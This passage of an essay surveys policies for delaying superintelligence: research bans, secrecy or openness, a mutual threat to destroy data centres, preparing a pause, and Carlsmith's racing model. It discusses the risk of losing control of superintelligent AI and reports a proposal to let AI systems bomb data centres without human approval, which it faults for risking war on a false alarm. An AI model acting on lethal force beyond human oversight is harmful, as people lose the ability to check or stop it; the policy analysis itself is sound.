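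Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", and the ones they propose would end many researchers' present careers. They point out that the American government can already forbid inventors to publish or use a patented idea that threatens national security, and has issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. They also cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Asilomar shows that scientists will accept limits on their own work, but MIRI would ask AI researchers to give up the central aim of their field, which is much more than the few kinds of experiment the biologists gave up.

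A ban could also slow alignment research. It is easiest to justify for those who, like MIRI, think superintelligence is likely to be fatal. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower could reasonably refuse to give up decades of medical and scientific progress, especially for a ban that might fail anyway.

Secrecy is less disruptive because the leading laboratories can carry on, but it gains less time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls slowing down unilaterally "burning a lead" and notes that it lasts only as long as the lead does. If everyone races to build up a lead, nobody may have much of one to use. Secrecy also hides dangerous work from people who might object to it.

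*AI 2040* therefore proposes the opposite policy. Companies would have to publish their research but could keep their weights private, and governments would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* predicts that this would leave about ten companies in three to six countries with at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for publication because people could learn which methods are frightening and stop using them.

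Openness would make it harder for one company or government to gain sole control of superintelligence. But it would also give every hidden project the latest published methods, which would shorten the time that hidden chips remain harmless. A plan that relies on openness therefore has to be finished sooner than one that keeps its methods secret.

### Threatening to destroy data centres

Threats can deter a government from openly breaking an agreement, however much compute is required at the time. *AI 2040* uses a version called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, which goes further than MAIM. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country.

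The arrangement removes much of the uncertainty about whether a rival could find and damage a project, but the rival might still choose not to act. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. The American project might already have copied its best model elsewhere, in which case retaliation wouldn't restore the balance.

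China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because otherwise the United States could quickly rebuild. By the 2030s of the scenario, that would mean destroying most of both countries' physical economies. Forethought doubts that leaders would do this, particularly if they were less afraid of superintelligence than the predecessors who signed the deal. One fix it offers is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could start a war before anyone checked it.

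The ordinary form of the threat imposes little burden as long as nobody carries it out, and it may last for some years while large projects stay visible. To make it last longer, governments have to expose more and more of their economies to attack. They seem unlikely to accept that unless they already trust each other enough to make a simpler agreement work.

### Using the delay

Better defences and safety research can reduce the harm when a control fails but, unlike the other options, don't make the control last longer. Against terrorists, the preparations Toner recommends are probably the best use of a delay, because they remain useful however little compute an attacker needs. Their main drawback is the expense, but much of the spending would be worthwhile even without AI.

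Scher and colleagues doubt that defences could ever be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to stop. Even if defences eventually succeed, there may be a dangerous period before they do. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for. These are strong reasons not to rely on defences alone, but they don't count against building defences while other controls still work.

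*AI 2040* would use its ten-year slowdown to look for a reliable method of aligning superintelligence, with help from AI systems as capable as the best human researchers. MIRI doubts that this would work. Ten years may be enough if such systems can help, but if they can't, the decade would end with the problem still unsolved and far more chips in the world.

### Preparing the option to stop

Governments could prepare to halt AI development without first agreeing on how long a halt should last, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". He argues that if people accept that humanity would need a pause to survive some realistic scenarios, but oppose any ability to pause, they have no plan for those scenarios. He also disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical safety research to concentrate on slowing AI.

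Carlsmith uses a simple model to question the idea that rivals are bound to race. In it, humanity faces a 50% risk of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you reduce the risk by racing too. If the rival is waiting, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you have good reason to wait as well. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it believes the other is doing, and inspections could make waiting rational by showing that the other side has stopped. Carlsmith acknowledges that the model fails if one leader doesn't believe in the danger.

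The machinery for stopping AI everywhere could concentrate power in whoever controls it, even if it is never used. A badly timed pause might help authoritarian governments gain ground, or cause a backlash that made later restraint harder. It could also let unused chips and methods accumulate, a criticism Forethought makes of *AI 2040*. Carlsmith therefore thinks that a particular pause could be a mistake even while a serious risk of losing control remained.

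Many of the first steps are cheap and easy to reverse. Scher and colleagues suggest tracing chips, paying for trial inspections, setting up a hotline between Washington and Beijing, and not building secret data centres. These measures would be useful whether a pause lasted two years or twenty, and most would also help governments enforce export controls.

Starting early matters because the margin shrinks during preparation. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to develop. Suppose governments began only after deciding to stop, and set a cap on the day of the decision. If the margin shrank by a factor of 3 each year, the cap would lose between two-thirds and eight-ninths of it before inspectors could enforce the cap. At a factor of 10 each year, it would lose between 90% and 99%.
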